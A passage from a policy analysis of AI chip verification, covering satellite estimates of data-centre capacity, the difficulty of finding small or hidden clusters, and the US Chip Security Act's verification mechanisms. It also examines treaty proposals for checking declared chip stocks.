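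Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. An H100 server draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, so a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 70,000 H100s.

Judging by the specifications, real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate. In practice, where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But the researchers had tuned the model using the same reference data, so this range probably overstates its accuracy. They also calculate that 80 per cent of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, or about 50,000 to 98,000 H100s.

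Assuming the wrong type of chip adds another error. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses less efficient Chinese chips. The same power would run about 119,000 H100s, so an analyst who assumed the site contained H100s would overestimate its computing power by almost half.

Some mistakes are much larger. Epoch AI's researchers estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, unrealistic for a building of that size, because they mistook its air-cooled equipment for cooling towers. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images,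 which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total power. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### Owners without addresses

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent. It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, so at least 12 million chips had a known owner but no identified site.

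Coverage has since grown. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put its coverage at an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 15 per cent, which was a share of chips rather than computing power. Epoch AI also gives priority to the most powerful sites. Its *Data Centers* page lists 99 sites totalling 20.4 GW, or about 206 MW each on average. The project has therefore mapped roughly half of the world's AI computing power by finding very large buildings, most of which nobody was trying to hide.

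Owners are easier to identify because the evidence comes from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page divides estimated chip sales among companies using their own disclosures and analysts' estimates. The resulting totals don't show where each company keeps its chips. A cloud company may spread them over dozens of sites, some in rented halls. If analysts estimate that it owns a million chips, give or take 10 per cent, a site with 100,000 could go unnoticed because it is within the margin of error. The page also tracks only ownership, and most leading AI developers use chips that belong to someone else.

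Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit seems too optimistic for a treaty because it assumes that chips with known owners are not in hidden sites. A government could tell a well-known company not to declare one of its sites.

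### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Governments have to prevent the use of monitored chips to break the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They then ask what happens to each task if a violation needs fewer chips, as it may when algorithms improve.

As the limit falls, the first two tasks become more expensive because more people can afford a violation. They still work chip by chip, so a monitored chip stays monitored whether the limit is 100,000 chips or 100. A search depends on the size of the site, because a smaller site resembles many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to fail before the other two tasks do.

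| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Usual cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | Found on 43% of US commercial buildings |

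A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling would look like a shop's air conditioning. The power figures are rounded. By Epoch AI's formula, 10,000 H100s would need about 14 MW before cooling, and newer chips would need less electricity for the same computing performance.

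Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, but the evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where detection stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

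The line may also be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the program, and they assume that nobody is hiding the site. They write that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if somebody were hiding it. Recognising a data centre is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI warns that its own search misses sites below 100 MW.

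Sites below the line could still matter. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach this total in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of that speed, the rate assumed earlier for the EU threshold.

A state could also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, each drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could afford to do this even if it made training 30 per cent more expensive. But discovering any one site could expose the whole project. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one discovery would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

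More efficient chips will make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that lasted for five years, the computing power that once required a 10 MW site would require only about 1 MW.

### How many buildings to check

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated, with 70 per cent confidence, that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. They put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. They thought the first range was probably too low because it left out some company-owned and Chinese sites, and the construction boom since then will have added more. Even so, the estimates show that including smaller data centres in a search greatly increases the number of sites to check.

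Suppose ten of the candidates are secret AI sites, and a check catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

| Sites of concern | Candidates | Secret sites flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 9 | 7–26 | 25–58% |
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 9 | 200–600 | 1–4% |

In the first case, inspectors could visit every flagged site within a few weeks. In the second, they would visit hundreds of innocent companies, many in countries that might refuse access.

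The real search would be harder still, because a secret site would not be openly identified as a data centre. The United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers among which a load of 0.1 MW would not stand out. A 2 per cent error rate would produce 20,000 false alarms per million customers. The assumed catch rate of 90 per cent is also far too high for a site this small, since neither the images nor the electricity records would contain anything distinctive.

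Comparing images with electricity records would remove many false alarms at larger sites. The records may show that an ordinary-looking building draws an unusual amount of power, and the images may show that a heavy user of power is a paper mill.

### Data centres under water

In September 2026 Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a large model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice. Underwater data centres already exist, but they are small. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan.

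The cluster in the study would need 150 to 200 MW. Housing it underwater would take 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, covering between 1.7 and 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater unit has used as much as 2 MW. Undersea cables can carry enough power, and seawater is an excellent coolant. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Some of these faults need a technician to clean or reconnect a part. Nobody can do that inside a sealed pod, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment.

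Teague and colleagues considered detection by heat, sound and satellite imaging. For heat, they estimated how much the cluster would warm the water flowing past it:

temperature rise = *P* / (*C* × *v* × *w* × *h*),

where *P* is the heat released, *C* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster and *h* is the depth of water that mixes. A 200 MW cluster 100 metres wide, with 10 metres of mixing, would warm the water by 0.3 °C in a current of 0.17 metres a second. Coastal currents are usually faster, and the sea surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in relatively stable areas. In a current of half a metre a second, the rise would be only 0.1 °C. Infrared satellites would therefore probably miss the cluster, except in shallow or very calm water.

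Sound is slightly more promising. The cluster's electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor could probably detect the sound from 5 to 20 km away. But territorial waters extend about 22 km from the coast, so the sensor would usually have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make similar sounds. An underwater drone with sonar could confirm what was there, though an alert host could detect the drone.

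Optical and radar satellites cannot see pods of chips 30 metres underwater, but they can observe the work needed to install them. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle large power cables. Few shipyards can build the pressure-resistant hulls. Ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify those that have stopped broadcasting. If a state had finished the work before monitoring began, satellites would have missed it, although visits by repair ships might still reveal the site.

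Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but unlikely, because a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier to use. They still recommend that intelligence agencies follow the technology. Their conclusion seems sound for the sea, even though the calculations are rough and the estimate of the cluster's loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way. It is less reassuring about land, because they did not make similar calculations for mines or disguised factories, which they consider the more likely hiding places.

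### People who know

Insiders can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

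Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful to foreign verifiers for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful at every size down to 16. These ratings are judgements, not measured success rates, and the one for whistleblowers looks optimistic for small sites, which have fewer staff who could report them.

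If *N* people know about a site and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*.

If each of 200 people has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. A state can lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening to punish anyone who talks, and many of the people who build or maintain a site may not know what it is for. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because a treaty like theirs would exist only if worry about AI were widespread. The public may be worried, but a government would be unlikely to pick worried people for a secret project.

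Inspectors can use interviews to reach people who would not volunteer information. They could ask equipment suppliers, cooling technicians and data-centre staff about their work and compare the answers with the declared sites. Interviews in front of the employer would be of little use, so inspectors would need private access to the staff, and the staff would need protection.

A report can be mistaken or malicious, but even an imprecise one can be useful. If a technician names a town with 50 plausible buildings, a check that wrongly flags 2 per cent of buildings will produce about one false alarm, compared with hundreds in a worldwide search.

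### Tracking new chips instead

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory. If governments did this perfectly for every new chip, they would have to search for undeclared chips only once, when an agreement began, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Such tracking is plausible because production is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging of AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today, and it would be larger and easier to find than the sites that used its chips. As a last resort, governments could halt chip production.

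Tracking, like a registry, leaves out chips sold before it began. If owners failed to declare 1 per cent of the existing 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be missing from the records, enough for 20 sites with 10,000 chips each.

Scher and colleagues propose to find existing clusters in stages. Monitoring would begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those with more than 1,000, and by day 100 at those with more than 100. Smaller clusters would take up to two years. Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they contain most of the chips and could be used to break the rules fastest. But it also gives the owners of small clusters months to move them, and satellites are least likely to find small clusters.

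Hidden chips will also wear out slowly. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year measured at the US supercomputing centre, less than 5 per cent would fail in ten years, though the rate may rise with age. Companies normally discard old chips because newer ones are better, but a secret project that cannot buy newer ones would have good reason to keep its old ones running. If better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, a hidden stock that was too small to matter when the agreement began could become large enough later.

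## What laws and treaty proposals accept as proof

A law against chip diversion has to specify what evidence it accepts and who must supply it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require checks on exported AI chips, would accept several kinds, from a count of the chips in a data hall to a timed reply from a chip. Proposals for international agreements would require much more, because the government that keeps the records may also be hiding chips.

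### The bill's path through Congress

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the measure.

The original Senate text of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip (U.S. Congress). Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered a choice of methods, including audits and company statements. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* would have added a version to that year's defence bill, but it did not become law. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security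 Act*).

The sponsors then turned to the next defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed another version on 28 June. The House passed its defence bill 219–206 on 22 July, while the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final package. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December.

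The bill was not yet law when Eastland reported this the next day. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed very little, so the June version is a reasonable guide, though details may differ.

| Version | What Commerce must require | Deadline | Reports of possible diversion |
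|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Mandatory |
| March 2026 | Any accepted mechanism | One year | Mandatory |
| June 2026 | Any accepted mechanism | One year | Commerce may require them |

### What the June text requires

The June text covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall under certain export-control classifications and that their makers designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The duty applies when someone exports a covered product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad when the rule begins would therefore seem to be exempt until someone sells or moves them, and smugglers are unlikely to report those sales or moves.

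Each covered product must have a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or a physical procedure. The text accepts four kinds:

1. **Audits:** periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
2. **Company statements:** periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable.
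3. **Delay tests:** timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
4. **Other methods:** anything else, including a combination, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are promises signed by people, not by a chip's secret key. A US company that makes one must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. The drafting is looser for foreign organisations, which Commerce can accept as reliable, because the condition about continuous control mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

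The Secretary of Commerce chooses among these methods after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. A US cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Japan, while a new neocloud in Malaysia would need delay tests and visits. This flexibility makes sense because the risk of diversion varies widely, but it also means the bill doesn't guarantee any particular standard of proof. Commerce could satisfy it with a demanding combination of checks or with an annual stock-take.

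The text would require reliable verification of whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", meaning countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce adds. This is narrower than confirming that a chip is at its declared address, so a chip sent from Malaysia to Thailand without permission could pass. Commerce would also have to study ways to detect chips illegally "diverted or accessed", but the mechanisms it must then require concern only diversion, not remote use. Controlling who rents the chips would still fall to the separate remote-access rule.

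### Deadlines and the duty to report

Commerce would begin an assessment on the day the bill became law. It would have 210 days to report to Congress on the methods it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue a final rule. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. The first mechanisms would have to use techniques already feasible when the bill became law.

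Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would assess possible improvements within two years and then annually for three more years. It could require any it found appropriate within two years of completing an assessment. Rehman (2026) calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that companies might not have to adopt improved mechanisms for about four years. If the improvement came from the last assessment, the wait could be about seven years.

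The reporting clause changed between March and June. The committee version told Commerce to require a report to BIS if a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited destination. Evidence of tampering would also trigger a report. The June version allowed the final rule to include this reporting duty but no longer required it.

The change from a rule that "includes" reporting to one that "may include" it could matter more than the choice of mechanism. Under the reporting duty, a chip that did not respond would count as a failure to confirm, even if nobody had evidence of smuggling. Without that duty, a company could run a good location check and not report the failures. Commerce could still demand the information under other powers, but only if officials knew to ask for it.

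The bill would also allow Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, and to require companies to supply the information. The result would be close to a national registry of exported chips. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, because it would help current enforcement and could later support treaty verification. The argument is sound, though the record would be only as accurate as the reports it is based on.

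### What the bill does not order

The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches (which disable chips remotely), geofencing (which stops chips from working outside an approved area), or location features that need physical changes to hardware. It would place no duties on factories that make chips to other companies' designs, or on owners of chips inside the United States.

These clauses limit what the bill orders Commerce to do, but they are not clearly a ban, because the bill also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. A company worried about future kill switches therefore has less protection than a quick reading suggests.

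Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case. Exporters also have an incentive to comply, because better evidence could bring them a larger market. Commerce's reports must include any recommendations for letting chips with security mechanisms go to more countries.

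### Comparing strength and cost

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University assessed these methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, the 2026 report that Tavenner discussed with Feldgoise. They judged delay tests and physical inspections the two best ways to verify a chip's location. An accompanying cost-benefit analysis found delay tests more cost-effective than inspections, according to CSET's *Export Controls*. The researchers concluded that a delay-test system with a few inspections would probably be most effective.

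IAPS estimated that a software-only delay system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. As a rough comparison, a BIS enforcement post costs $460,000 a year and makes 135 checks, so each visit costs about $3,400. At the same rate, a thorough inspection that takes four people a week costs about $35,000.

Suppose exporters have sent chips to 2,000 sites, and delay tests leave 5 per cent of them unresolved.

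| Approach | Approximate cost in the first year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief visit to every site | $7 million | Convincing replicas, and any move after the visit |
| Thorough inspection of every site | $71 million | Any move after the inspection |
| Delay tests, with thorough inspections of unresolved sites | Under $5 million | Copied keys, and landmarks that report false times |

The saving shrinks as more honest sites fail the delay test. If half the sites needed an inspection, the combined system would cost about $36 million. This could happen where landmarks are sparse, since IAPS thought nearby machines might fail the strict test more than half the time. Adding a few landmarks would be much cheaper than a thousand inspections. These figures leave out owners' spending to keep their chips reachable.

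Random inspections can catch cheating that delay tests miss. Visiting 50 of the 2,000 sites at random would add about $1.8 million. If 20 sites had fooled the delay test, inspectors would have about a 40 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. That chance is modest, but a smuggler with several sites would face it every year.

Company statements are harder to compare because the company bears most of the cost and the quality varies. A cloud company that owns a site, employs its technicians and keeps every failed part can know a great deal about its chips, and it risks penalties under export law if its statement is false. But its staff may rely on the same inventory system for every statement, and the company benefits from finding nothing wrong. A statement is most useful when an outside auditor can test the records behind it.

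### The arguments over feasibility and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, has called the requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reported that Nvidia and other companies had made the same argument through an industry group. In a letter, technology trade associations asked for years of further review and for validation of the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect.

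Supporters reply that this demand is circular, because nobody can test a system at global scale until companies deploy it. CAIS Action Fund points out that Nvidia itself called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster, a physicist by training, has argued that much of the necessary technology is already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds makes it harder to argue that no such system can work.

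Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "feasible". Prototypes have shown that an H100 can respond to a landmark server. A company facing an investigation will care more about how often a worldwide system would flag honest owners. A trial could measure this before the final rule. If 3,000 honestly declared chips produced no false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, assuming each chip counts as an independent test. But if all 3,000 were in three buildings with good connections, the trial would reveal little about a building with a bad one. Commerce would need to test many sites, and its 210-day assessment is long enough for at least a first round.

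Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, made a broader case against the original bill. He argued that honest companies would bear the costs while sophisticated smugglers evaded the system, and that location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He is right about context, as the INF Tech case shows, but that is a reason to check customers as well as location. A location test can still establish that a rack sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai. His objection about burden is also weaker against the June text, which lets Commerce ask for less where the risk is lower.

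Another objection is that a feature meant to verify chips could make them less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location features could compromise the systems that use the chips, including those of US allies. Hoefer adds that a tracking system could expose sensitive sites. Supporters answer that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location through software would require little technical change.

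That answer deals better with the risk to the chip than with the risk to the data. A delay test doesn't require the ability to stop a chip or read its work, and an owner could limit the test to a few approved landmarks. But a central record of every exported chip's location would be a valuable target for spies, even if the test itself were harmless. Commerce could reduce this risk by restricting access to the record and deleting raw measurements after a short period.

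China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location tools could give the United States a backdoor, a hidden way into secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denied that they could. Transformer suggests that the bill helped prompt these concerns and notes that neither the bill nor a delay test requires a backdoor or a kill switch.

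Still, a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that a closed American product contains only what Nvidia says it does. The June text covers exports to any foreign country, so it would apply to chips that the United States had licensed for sale to China as well as to those at risk of smuggling. The worry may extend beyond China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that if location verification became a condition for licence exemptions, it could affect research institutions elsewhere in Asia and in Europe. Letting buyers examine the software and choose an independent operator for some of the landmarks would partly address this concern, but it would not rule out a weakness hidden in the chip.

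Rehman, by contrast, criticizes the bill's audit requirement as too weak. The bill accepts "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest company could have time to prepare. The text also doesn't specify who must do the counting, so an "inventory" could mean that the end user counts its own machines. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but these gaps are plain from the wording. The June text would allow Commerce to close them through regulations requiring an independent auditor, short notice and a random sample chosen from the manufacturer's list, but wouldn't oblige it to do so.

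### What treaty proposals ask for

An international agreement would need evidence that satisfies two governments that don't trust each other's companies or officials. Baker and colleagues propose a combination of evidence for this purpose, and Scher and Thiergart propose a similar one but emphasise different parts.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which they consider largely independent. One layer is security features inside the chips, and two more use separate devices: network taps, which record the data passing through a cluster's cables, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. A state would declare what its large clusters were doing, and the verifier would use the devices to check that declaration without seeing the confidential data. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which would help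 to find chips that the state had not declared.

The two separate devices would reduce China's need to trust an American chip designer. They could be built to a design that both governments had examined, or each government could supply its own. An inspector would still have to confirm that the devices were on the right cables and that no other cable bypassed them.

Scher and Thiergart give more weight to physical access. They acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that data centre inspections can often substitute for them. They combine this access with chip tracking from the factory and a search for undeclared sites. If two governments wanted an agreement next year, this approach would be more practical, because inspectors can start before engineers finish a new monitoring device. It would also be more intrusive. Inspections are useful because inspectors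 see things the host did not choose to show, but a government might refuse them for the same reason.

Both approaches need the same basic steps. Each state declares its chips and sites. The verifier compares the declaration with production and trade records, then inspects a sample of the declared sites. Devices monitor those sites between visits, while satellites, intelligence and insiders may reveal undeclared ones. A weakness in the declaration affects the later steps, because inspectors sample from the declared list and engineers attach devices only to clusters they know about.

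A treaty would also require the United States and China to accept the same checks on themselves. The Chip Security Act places no duties on owners of chips in the United States, but under a treaty, foreign inspectors or jointly approved devices would have to verify American data centres too. US companies that object to messages from a landmark server would presumably object much more to Chinese inspectors inside their data centres.

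### Reconciling production with declared stock

To find out whether a state has declared all its chips, a verifier can calculate how many it should have:

unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction − verified stock.

A positive result means that some chips are missing or one of the figures is wrong. The calculation is like the one for a single owner in a registry, but it also needs a production figure, which is harder to establish.

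A factory makes many chips on each wafer, a round slice of silicon, and some of them don't work. The verifier therefore has to know both the number of wafers and the yield, the share of chips that pass testing. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 large AI chips. At a yield of 80 per cent, it makes 4.8 million working chips. If it reports a yield of 78 per cent, it declares only 4.68 million and records the other 120,000 working chips as scrap.

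The verifier could check the reported yield by watching the test equipment, counting rejected chips and confirming their destruction. As a separate check, it could compare the three memory makers' sales with the chip factory's declared output. If each AI chip needs five stacks of fast memory, as an H100 does, those 120,000 undeclared chips would need 600,000 stacks. Packaging plants, which join the chips to their memory, could provide a third count.

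These records need to be very accurate, because 10,000 hidden chips would be only 0.2 per cent of a total of 4.8 million. If ordinary mistakes in counting, shipping and scrapping are that large, the verifier cannot tell a secret cluster from bad bookkeeping. Serial numbers help because they let the verifier identify which chips are missing and ask what happened to each one. The count has to start with the wafer, because serial numbers assigned only after testing would not catch chips that the factory had falsely reported as scrap.

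Trade records are more reliable when different countries record the same transaction. If Taiwan records the export of 50,000 chips and the buyer's government declares 40,000, the verifier can start by investigating the 10,000-chip gap. This check is weaker for chips that a state makes at home. Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre might not appear in any foreign sales record, so the verifier would need access to Chinese factories and their suppliers to check the declared number.

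### When the government is the suspect

Export officials often rely on another government to help investigate a company. Malaysia, for example, can search a warehouse, demand customs records and question the directors. But if the host government is hiding the chips, it can use those powers to keep them secret.

| Evidence | A company is hiding the chips | Its government is hiding the chips |
|---|---|---|
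| Customs and company records | Officials can compare them and punish forgery | Officials can help to create a consistent false account |
| Inspection | Local police can enforce access | The government can delay or refuse it |
| Chip signatures | Extracting many keys may cost too much | State laboratories can attack the keys or plant a weakness during design |
| Local landmark servers | The government can protect them | The government can get physical access to them |
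| Whistleblowers | The law may protect them | Security services may threaten them |

A government may defeat a check that would be too expensive for a smuggler to defeat, because it may pay many times the market price if it believes its security depends on a secret project. It can also prepare before the agreement takes effect, when nobody is watching the sites.

States have more to lose from exposure than smugglers do. A smuggler who loses one shipment can open another shell company, but a government caught hiding a large cluster could lose the whole agreement and prompt its rivals to resume the activity they had given up. Verification can therefore deter a state without making cheating impossible, if the state values the agreement and thinks exposure is reasonably likely.

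Refusing an inspection must also have consequences. An agreement could set a deadline for admitting inspectors, an alternative such as a joint visit, and a penalty if the state rejects both. Otherwise, a government with something to hide could leave every awkward request unresolved. The threat of lost sales, which encourages companies to admit export inspectors, would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips or has already bought enough.

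### When two checks are better than one

All these schemes combine evidence, but the benefit depends on why each check fails. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of diverted chips, and officials investigate if either one raises an alarm. If the failures are independent, a diverted chip escapes both checks with probability

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. If both checks trust the same serial-number label, a copied label defeats them together and 10 per cent still escape.

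Partial overlap causes most of the same damage. Suppose a shared fault, such as a false label, affects a share *s* of diverted chips and defeats both checks, while their other failures are independent. If each check misses a share *m* in total, the share that escapes both is

*s* + (*m* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*).

If *m* is 10 per cent and *s* is 6 per cent, about 6.2 per cent of the diverted chips escape. Even a shared fault affecting 1 per cent of them raises the share that escapes from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

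The rule for acting on alarms also matters. In the earlier case, 1,000 of 100,000 chips are diverted, each check wrongly flags 2 per cent of the remaining chips, and all failures are independent.

| Rule | Diverted chips missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 | 1,980 |
| Two checks on every chip, and either alarm counts | 10 | about 3,920 |
| Second check only on flagged chips, and both alarms must agree | 190 | about 40 |

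Running both checks on every chip finds more smuggling but doubles the false alarms. Using the second check only to confirm the first saves inspectors' time but lets more diverted chips through. An export agency with few inspectors may prefer to confirm alarms this way, while a treaty verifier who fears missing a secret cluster would have more reason to follow up an alarm from either check.

Under the Chip Security Act, an audit would add little to a company statement if both relied on the company's own inventory. A signed delay test and a surprise inspection would be a better pair because they have different weaknesses. A false label would not help a distant chip answer in time, and a slow network would not stop an inspector from opening a server. A copied key could still defeat both if the inspector identified the chip only by its signature.

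A treaty faces this problem on a larger scale. The chip features and monitoring devices in Baker and colleagues' scheme can watch declared clusters closely, but a hidden cluster may have none of them. Finding it would then depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing the site, all three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. But if one effective secrecy programme silenced staff, coached interviewees and misled foreign intelligence, that chance could be close to 50 per cent. Factory records kept in another country would be especially valuable because the state hiding the chips could not rewrite them.
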